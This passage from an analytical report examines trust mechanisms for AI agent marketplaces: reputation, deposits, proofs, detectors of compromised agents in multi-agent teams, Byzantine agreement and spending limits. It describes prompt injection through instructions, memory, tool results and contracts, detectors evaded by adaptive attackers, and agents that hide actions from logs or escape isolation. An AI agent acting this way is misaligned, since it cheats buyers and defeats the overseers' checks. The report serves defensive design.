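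MiniRep requires information about which agents share a base model, which is meant to come from a registry. In an open registry such as ERC-8004's, each agent's owner writes that entry, so someone who owns ten copies of one agent could claim that they run on ten different models. MiniRep also updates agents' records without checking their answers against the true one. If most agents make the same mistake, an agent that answers correctly may lose influence for disagreeing.

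### Finding bad agents from their messages

Other defences try to identify bad agents and cut them off. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a team as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each channel between agents. After every round of discussion, it turns what each agent has said into a list of numbers. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing channels of suspicious agents before the next round.

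The researchers trained the detector on labelled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, then tested it on other models. They used three kinds of attack, which put false information into an agent's instructions, memory or tool results. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output in a star-shaped network, where one agent connects the others.

| Model and attack | First answers | After three rounds | After three rounds with G-Safeguard |
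|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, instructions | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tools | 3% | 40% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, memory | 9% | 51% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tools | 7% | 17% | 25% |

The first three rows show how quickly false claims spread through a discussion and how much G-Safeguard reduced the spread. The detector also worked on larger teams than those in its training data, cutting the share from 51% to 12% in a team of 65 agents. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with G-Safeguard against tool attacks in all four network shapes tested.

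G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, but *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations alone. It simulates abnormal agents by adding random noise to the numbers that represent an agent's message, and trains the detector to separate these from normal agents. In use, the detector ranks agents by how little they resemble the rest of the group.

On familiar attacks, G-Safeguard did better, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.60 to 0.94 for BlindGuard. When G-Safeguard was trained only on attacks on instructions and then tested on attacks on memory, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.79. Both had an unrealistic advantage because exactly three agents were bad and the system always flagged three. A buyer rarely knows how many agents are bad, and a rule that always flags three would remove three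 members of an honest team.

A more basic weakness of looking for the odd one out is that the honest agents may be the ones who stand out, as when three of five reviewers give the same false answer. *GroupGuard* (2026) observes that most studies consider malicious agents acting individually and overlook organised groups. A related method flags agents whose scores differ from the majority's. Against attackers who knew how it worked, it identified the malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases on average, according to *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025).

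More recently, Xu and colleagues found that graph-based detectors had an F1 score of 0.72 against stealthy attacks when agents spoke in fixed rounds, but only 0.38 when each agent worked at its own pace. Their system, AcMAS, tries to repair a compromised agent by moving its hidden state back towards normal. Teams completed 97% of their tasks this way, compared with 83% when a defence isolated suspected agents, because isolation may remove an agent the team needs.

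Defenses can also fail against new kinds of attack. *INFA-Guard* (2026) presents a successor to G-Safeguard that also monitors apparently normal agents for early signs that false claims are spreading to them. In tests for *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a competing system, INFA-Guard's performance fell from 92.5% to 51.8% as new attacks arrived. OpenEvoShield lost 1.5 to 2.5 points with each new attack and recovered within eight rounds, though these figures come from its developers.

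Most of these detectors look for attackers. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that the main evaluations of graph methods did not focus on agents that fail innocently, for example because they rely on outdated data. A reviewer that honestly misreads an amendment may look normal to these detectors.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Reviewers that exchange messages may also need to agree on one answer without anyone in charge. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. Without signatures, a group of n members, f of them Byzantine, can guarantee agreement only if f < n/3, a bound that *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) attributes to Lamport and co-authors. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine member, and at least seven to tolerate two.

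A group of three agents is too small to handle one bad member. Suppose A tells B "yes", but C tells B that A said "no". Either A gave two different answers or C is lying, and B can't tell which. With a fourth member, B gets another report of what A said and can follow the majority. Signatures make the task easier because C can't forge a signed message from A.

An agreement protocol operating within the bound guarantees that all honest members finish with the same answer. If they all started with the same answer, it also guarantees that they keep it. That answer can still be wrong. If the honest reviewers all run on a model that misreads 60 days as 30, they will all finish with "30 days".

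A group of seven with two liars meets the bound. For the majority to be right, at least four of the five honest reviewers must be right. If each is right 80% of the time, that happens 74% of the time. The protocol can ensure that everyone accepts the same result, but that result will be wrong in about a quarter of cases.

### Language models that try to agree

The bound assumes that honest members follow the protocol exactly, and language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Even without bad members, the groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. A few Byzantine members reduced success further. Most failures were timeouts or discussions that never converged, and subtle changes to the agreed value were less common. It would be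 safer to let models supply the answers and have ordinary software run the agreement protocol.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports more optimistic results. On school maths problems, its language-model groups often kept their consensus with more bad members than the bound allows, in some cases six out of seven. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers the worst possible attack, while a test covers only the attacks the researchers tried. With six bad members out of seven, only one agent is honest, so the result is better evidence that a capable model can resist bad advice than that honest agents can agree under attack.

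Other groups gave in to bad advice. In a programming test by Ebrahimi and colleagues, a single agent solved 32% of 50 problems before discussion and 16% after. In the G-Safeguard tests, the DeepSeek agents' share of bad answers rose from 25% to 74% in three rounds. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats weak but honest agents as faulty members and measures strong and weak agents separately before and after discussion, which is useful because a rise in the group's average could hide a fall among its best members.

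### Choosing reviewers and testing them

The buyer can avoid much of this persuasion by collecting every reviewer's answer before any of them sees another's. It should also choose reviewers with different owners and base models. If three of its five reviewers share a model and always make the same mistakes, the buyer should give them one vote between them, for a total of three votes.

To set the weights, the buyer needs questions whose answers it has checked itself. Suppose it has read 50 of the contracts, and a reviewer got 40 of them right. The reviewer's accuracy is roughly 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, so the weight of its vote could reasonably be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. With so much uncertainty, equal votes may do about as well as estimated weights, unless some reviewers are clearly worse.

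The checked questions must also resemble the ones that matter, and the reviewers must not be able to tell which questions are being checked. Even then, a reviewer with a good record could lie once, about the largest supplier's contract, so the buyer should read that contract itself.

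## Which mechanism holds against which kind of bad agent, and how can they be combined?

Independent reviewers can help the buyer check a payment term, but the buyer also has to decide what evidence to ask a seller for before the job. That choice depends on the kind of bad agent the buyer has to guard against. In this table, "proof" covers zero-knowledge proofs, attestations and results that a program can check.

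| Kind of agent | Reputation | Stake | Proof | Attention-based trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | Yes, with enough genuine reports on similar jobs | Yes, if mistakes cost the owner money and it knows how often the agent fails | Only if the proof covers the result, not just the computation | For obvious faults, but rarely for a wrong date |
| Dishonest, but wants more business | Yes, if its future business is worth more than cheating | Yes, if the deposit is large enough for the chance of detection | Yes, against skipped work or a cheaper model | Weak, because it can reword a message until it passes |
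| Cheats once and leaves | Only if new names are expensive or newcomers get only small jobs | Yes, if the deposit backs this job alone and stays locked until faults come to light | Yes, because its history doesn't matter | Weak, because it can test its message in advance |
| One owner with many identities | Only from a starting point the buyer has reason to trust | Yes, if every identity and job needs its own deposit | Yes, because extra identities don't help | No, because it scores each message separately |
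| Compromised | Not before the first bad reports | It gives the owner a reason to prevent attacks, but doesn't restrain the attacker | Only if the proof covers the result or a limit on the action | Sometimes, if the detector has trained on similar messages |
| Saboteur that accepts a loss | No | Only if the likely penalty outweighs its outside gain | Yes, for whatever the proof covers | Weak, because it can test its message in advance |

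### Where good evidence misleads

A compromised agent keeps its good record. That record is some evidence of how well the agent resists attacks because, as Hu and Rong point out, agents that repeatedly fall for prompt injection collect bad reports and lose valuable work. But it can't cover a new attack, or one aimed only at this buyer, such as a malicious instruction planted in the buyer's contracts.

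A proof can be valid even when the promised model's answer is wrong, and it can also be incomplete. Hu and Rong warn of agents that prove only the actions that reflect well on them. For example, a seller that has promised a signed log of everything it does with the contracts can leave out one entry and correctly sign the rest.

An attacker who is willing to lose a deposit can treat it as the price of an attack. With a $1,000 deposit and a one-in-four chance of detection, a saboteur loses $100 on average and can cost the buyer up to $1,000.

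A fluent false message is hard to detect because the evidence against it is outside the message. A detector given only the table can't determine whether 30 days should be 60, because the answer is in the contract. Giving the detector the contract could help, but then the buyer's model would be doing much of the seller's job.

### Cost, delay, privacy and newcomers

| | Cost | Delay | Privacy | What a newcomer needs |
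|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Little to read, more to filter | None before the job, but reports of bad work can take weeks | A public record shows who hired whom | Small jobs first, or an endorsement |
| Stake | About 27 cents a day for $1,000, if capital costs 10% a year | The money stays locked until the time for complaints ends | An arbiter may have to see the work | Money or an insurer |
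| Proof | $4.40 for the contract job with Sable, or a fraction of a cent extra with a confidential GPU | An hour and 45 minutes with Sable, little with the GPU | Some proofs hide the model's weights, and a TEE can hide the contracts from the seller's owner | A suitable model or machine |
| Attention-based trust | Running a small model | Under half a second per message with A-Trust | The seller reveals nothing beyond its message | Nothing |

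Reputation is therefore the cheapest evidence for the buyer, but the hardest for a newcomer to provide. A deposit or a proof can get a seller its first serious job. Its record can then start to replace some of the more expensive evidence.

### Six trust models and four tiers

Hu and Rong's November 2025 comparison covers six trust models: reputation, stake, proof, claims, briefs and constraints. Claims are an agent's descriptions of itself, such as its agent card. Briefs are credentials, usually signed by a third party. Constraints are technical limits on what an agent can do. The comparison does not include attention-based trust.

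They then propose four tiers, with stricter requirements as the possible harm grows:

| Tier | Typical action | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries and drafts | Claims, any available credentials, read-only access |
| T1 | Small, reversible payments and changes | Signed requests, narrow permissions, a small refundable bond |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Proofs, attestations or several validators, and a stake or insurance that matches the worst possible loss |
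| T3 | Safety-critical work | All the mechanisms together, with human approval and limits that nobody can override |

At T1, a minimum reputation can help lift the limits on a new agent. At T2, reputation may help rank the candidates but never replaces proof. The analysis is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how much loss the tiers would prevent.

The conclusion that high-impact actions should require proof and stake is convincing for payments and access to data. Xiong and colleagues found that ratings can cost less than a cent to fake, and even a seller with a genuine record can exploit it to cheat on its most valuable job. A $200 limit on each order works whatever the seller's history.

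The conclusion is weaker for the quality of work. A proof can show which model produced the table, but the buyer still needs a record of earlier results to know how often that model gets such tables right. An insurer that covers the worst possible loss also needs a record to set its premium, so past performance affects the decision even at T2. A more defensible rule would let a good record help decide who does the work, but wouldn't let it remove the limit on the loss from a single failure.

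### Work that nobody can specify

Reputation is most important where success is a matter of judgement. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend dividing a task until each part is easy to verify. But they acknowledge that open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. Dividing such work doesn't always help, because a program can check every figure in a report on which suppliers to keep without showing whether the advice is good.

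Suppose a seller charges $200 for such a report, and careful advice costs it $150 to prepare. An arbiter rejects 40% of worthless reports, but also 20% of careful ones. Honest work then pays at least as well as cheating only if the deposit is at least

150 / (0.40 − 0.20) − 200 = $550.

But a careful seller loses its fee and deposit, $750 in all, one time in five. That costs it $150 on average and turns its $50 profit into a $100 loss. The fee would have to rise to $300 for the seller to break even.

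Opinions with the same error rates are much more useful in large numbers. About 55 independent reports are enough to tell a careful seller from a worthless one, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. This works even if no single client is a reliable judge, as long as the reports come from real clients.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Constraints protect the buyer by reducing the loss from a failure, however likely that failure is. Suppose the buyer's payment software holds back any payment whose terms have changed since last year, and this reduces the loss from a bad table from $1,000 to $500. The threshold for hiring then falls from 0.83 to 0.71, so a seller with an estimate of 4/5 (0.8) becomes worth hiring.

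*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example of such limits in a machine-readable file. A shopping agent may place orders but can't open the shop's administration pages. It can make up to 20 requests an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and only with partners whose trust score is at least 60. It can't pass its authority to another agent, and the authority expires after three months.

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent that subcontracts pass on only the permissions the smaller task needs. For example, a seller that hires a translator would share only the foreign-language contracts. They would also cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly dropped. That could stop a compromised agent quickly, but it would make false complaints more damaging. In a registry where anyone can rate anyone, a competitor could easily use them to interrupt an honest agent's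 work.

Limits can fail too. An agent may escape from its isolated environment, or an attacker may trick it into misusing permissions it legitimately holds, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Limits also don't correct false content sent through a permitted channel. For example, a seller with no access to the buyer's bank account can still put a wrong date in the table.

### What each mechanism needs from the others

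A deposit is useful only if somebody can establish a fault, and a rating is useful only if the reviewer really hired the agent. Kroehl's system therefore requires both agents to sign a record of each dealing. He argues that this makes identities hard to fake because a forger would need to compromise somebody's key. That is true if the forger invents a dealing with a stranger's agent, but an owner who invents both agents holds both keys and can sign a false record.

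Weighted votes need a record of which reviewers were right, and an attention-based detector needs examples of good and bad messages. All of these depend on somebody checking at least some results against the truth. If nobody reads the contracts, more ratings, validators and deposits won't reveal whether the payment dates are correct.

Reputation and stake can strengthen each other. Suppose the seller would lose its future business as well as its deposit if caught. With future business worth V, the required deposit falls to

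c/q − F − V,

where c is the cost of honest work, q the chance of detection and F the fee. For the contract job, a 10% chance of detection requires a deposit of $1,300. A seller that makes $50 per honest table and values $1 from its next job at 90 cents today has future business worth $450, so $850 is enough. If it can easily return under a new name, V is much smaller and the buyer should ask for the full amount.

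Gatta and colleagues show why an agent's stake may need to grow with its reputation. In their model, clients give an agent more money to handle as its reputation improves. The agent can earn an honest fee on that money, or take a share of it and start again. They set the fee at 6% and the share at 70%, so an agent that handles $1,000 per period can earn $60 honestly or take $700. If it values $1 from the next period at 90 cents, earning $60 in every period is worth $600 today. Every additional $1,000 therefore adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of honesty.

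A stake equal to 20% of the money reverses this by cutting the gain from cheating to $500. If locking up the stake costs 2% per period, honest income falls to $56, which is worth $560 today. If locking it up cost more than 10% per period, a larger stake would have the opposite effect on how temptation changes with reputation, because it would reduce the value of honest work faster than the gain from cheating. These simple comparisons apply when reputation changes slowly. Gatta and colleagues have no data from real markets.

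### When two checks fail together

Suppose each of two checks lets through 20% of bad sellers. If their failures are independent, only 4% of bad sellers pass both. If the same 20% pass both, the second check still has to be run but stops no additional bad sellers.

This could easily happen with ratings and validators under ERC-8004, where the seller's owner chooses the validator. If a buyer asks for five good ratings and a validator's approval, the owner can create five fake clients and a fake validator, and the extra identity costs almost nothing. The approval would add real protection if the buyer drew the validator at random from a list that the owner doesn't control.

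A seller and a judge that run on the same model can also fail together. Tomašev and colleagues list prompt injection against AI judges among the threats to delegated work. With a shared model, an instruction hidden in a contract may make the seller report a false date and the judge approve it. Similarly, if an arbiter's ruling decides both whether the seller keeps its deposit and how it is rated next, one bribe protects the deposit and the rating.

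### A combined design with attack tests

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) combines reputation with a limit on payments. Each agent extends a dollar amount of trust to agents it knows. A $200 payment can go ahead only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry $200 in total. The payment reserves that amount on every link it uses.

If the buyer then gives a good report, the links become available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller rises by $200. A bad report permanently removes the reserved trust from the links but doesn't return the payment, which the seller has already received.

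As with a maximum-flow score, false identities don't help an attacker. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a group of dishonest ones, the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk there, however many identities the group has. A newcomer gets its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee, in return for which a "trust root", an agent that the system assumes to be honest, extends trust to it. A $200 fee gets the newcomer $200 of trust, so a cheat that takes one $200 payment and leaves only recovers its fee. An honest seller that earns $50 per table needs four jobs to recover the same fee, though it could start with a smaller fee and smaller jobs.

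Dishonest buyers could also attack by paying honest sellers and then giving them bad reports, which would use up trust between honest agents. The design limits this damage by capping the length of a chain. With at most four links, each $100 that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $300 of trust among them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local copy of an Ethereum-type blockchain, using artificial workloads and a network based on Ethereum transactions from 2026. With up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Attacks built to destroy as much trust as possible reached but didn't exceed the theoretical maximum. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. Because the limits follow from the mathematics, the tests mainly show that the software enforces them. They don't show how real buyers and sellers would behave.

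The design also doesn't stop a seller from building a good reputation and then exploiting it. After twenty honest $200 jobs for different buyers, a seller with $200 of trust from a root could put up to $4,200 of payments at risk at once. The limit covers only payments, so a bad table could still cost the buyer $800 in late charges and repairs. The guarantee also fails if a trust root is dishonest.

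### Designs without attack tests

Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run a registry of agents since March 2026, so part of its design is in use. The registry has only dozens of agents, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested its defences against a large attack. A planned addition would let outsiders check whether a marketplace or group of companies had followed its own admission rules. Anyone could download the published data and repeat the calculation. The result would be positive only if all five of these conditions held:

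- 31 days have passed since the group published its thresholds, and no qualified participant has objected.
- At least 101 participants have passed a check for false identities.
- They belong to at least four independent clusters.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

Repeating a calculation shows that the result follows from the data, but if the data are false, everyone gets the same wrong answer. The clusters are an obvious target. The system treats two participants as connected if their sets of endorsers overlap by at least 80%. By the usual measure, two participants with ten endorsers each, eight of them shared, overlap by only 67% and can count as independent. An owner might therefore need to vary only a few endorsements to make its identities look independent, provided they also passed the other checks.

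*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes limits for agents that make payments, so its trust score would apply to the buyer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to five factors: verified code, successful payments, consistent behaviour, time in operation and a lack of anomalies. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. Its stated expiry date was 26 September 2026.

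| Trust score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum time at the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days |

A new buyer agent would need at least three weeks before it could make the $200 payment. The limits would contain most early fraud, and a cap on each developer's total spending would stop developers from evading them by using a hundred agents. But a good record would increase the damage from a stolen key, because the thief would inherit the agent's limits. Sharif admits that a patient attacker could reach the top level after about 60 days. He suggests that operating honestly for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in, but this seems doubtful when the reward could be $200,000 a day.

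Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework that combines more mechanisms than the others, but they report no experiments. The seller puts up a stake, and its work counts as successful unless the buyer objects in time and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. An error found after the deadline still lowers the seller's reputation. This suits the contract job, where a wrong date may cause no trouble until the seller has its stake back.

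A seller that subcontracts remains responsible to the buyer for the whole job and has to recover any loss from its subcontractor. Agents with good reputations would work with little supervision, which saves money but gives a compromised agent more freedom. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that elaborate checks can cost more than a small task is worth, and they warn that safety could become too expensive for poorer users.

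### Checks for the $200 job

With an estimate of 4/5 and no further protection, the buyer would lose an average of $40. It can hold the fee with an arbiter, ask for a $400 deposit and spend $20 comparing 25 random rows with the contracts before it uses the table. If it finds an error and the arbiter agrees, the buyer gets back its fee and receives the deposit. Leaving out the arbiter's charges, its average results are:

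| If the table is bad | No checks | Row check and refund | Row check, refund and deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 rows are wrong | −$40 | $130 | $206 |
| 1 of 100 rows is wrong | −$40 | −$10 | $10 |

The row check provides most of the protection when errors are common, and the deposit makes the job worthwhile even when a single wrong date causes all the damage. But the buyer makes $380 from a rejected table and $180 from a good one. That gives it a reason to reject good work, so the arbiter has to confirm each error. The buyer should also read the largest supplier's contract every time, since an attacker has the most to gain by changing that row.

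A $4.40 proof adds little here, because the row check can find wrong dates whatever caused them. The buyer also doesn't need attention-based screening if ordinary software accepts only a whole number of days and names from the buyer's own supplier list, so a hidden instruction can't get through. If the contracts are confidential, the buyer should require a TEE with an endorsement from a large cloud operator, because physical attacks can defeat a TEE in the seller's office.

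### When failure costs $100,000

Suppose the table also determines which supply contracts the company cancels, and a wrong cancellation costs it $100,000. If nothing else changes, p has to exceed 0.998. Under the beta formula, the seller needs 499 good reports and no bad ones to exceed that threshold, and 499 false ratings on Base would cost about $1.35.

A deposit equal to the possible loss would cost the seller about $27 a day, using up its $50 profit in two days. A proof would show only that the promised model was the one that chose the wrong contract.

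It is better if the table alone can't trigger a cancellation. The company's software could require two approvals for each one, from an employee who reads the contract and from a second agent, with a different owner and model, that reads it without seeing the employee's answer. Suppose the employee charges $60 and misses 2% of errors, while the agent charges $20 and misses 10%. If they miss errors independently, 0.2% of bad tables lead to a wrong cancellation. With a refund for every bad table the two reviewers catch, the buyer gains an average of $40 at p = 4/5.

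If the agent misses every error the employee misses, for example because both receive a copy of the contract without its latest amendment, 2% of bad tables get through. The average gain of $40 then becomes a loss of $320. The agent and the employee should therefore get the contract from separate sources.

Checking before the cancellation also makes a small deposit more effective. Suppose a saboteur would gain $100,000 from a wrong cancellation. It collects only if both checks fail, which has a 0.2% chance of happening, so its average gain from the fee and the sabotage is about $200. A deposit of about $151 is enough to make honest work pay better, and the buyer already holds $400. This assumes a deliberate falsehood is as easy to catch as an honest mistake. But a saboteur would look for a clause that both readers are likely to misunderstand, so the company should also limit how many contracts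 its software can cancel in a day.
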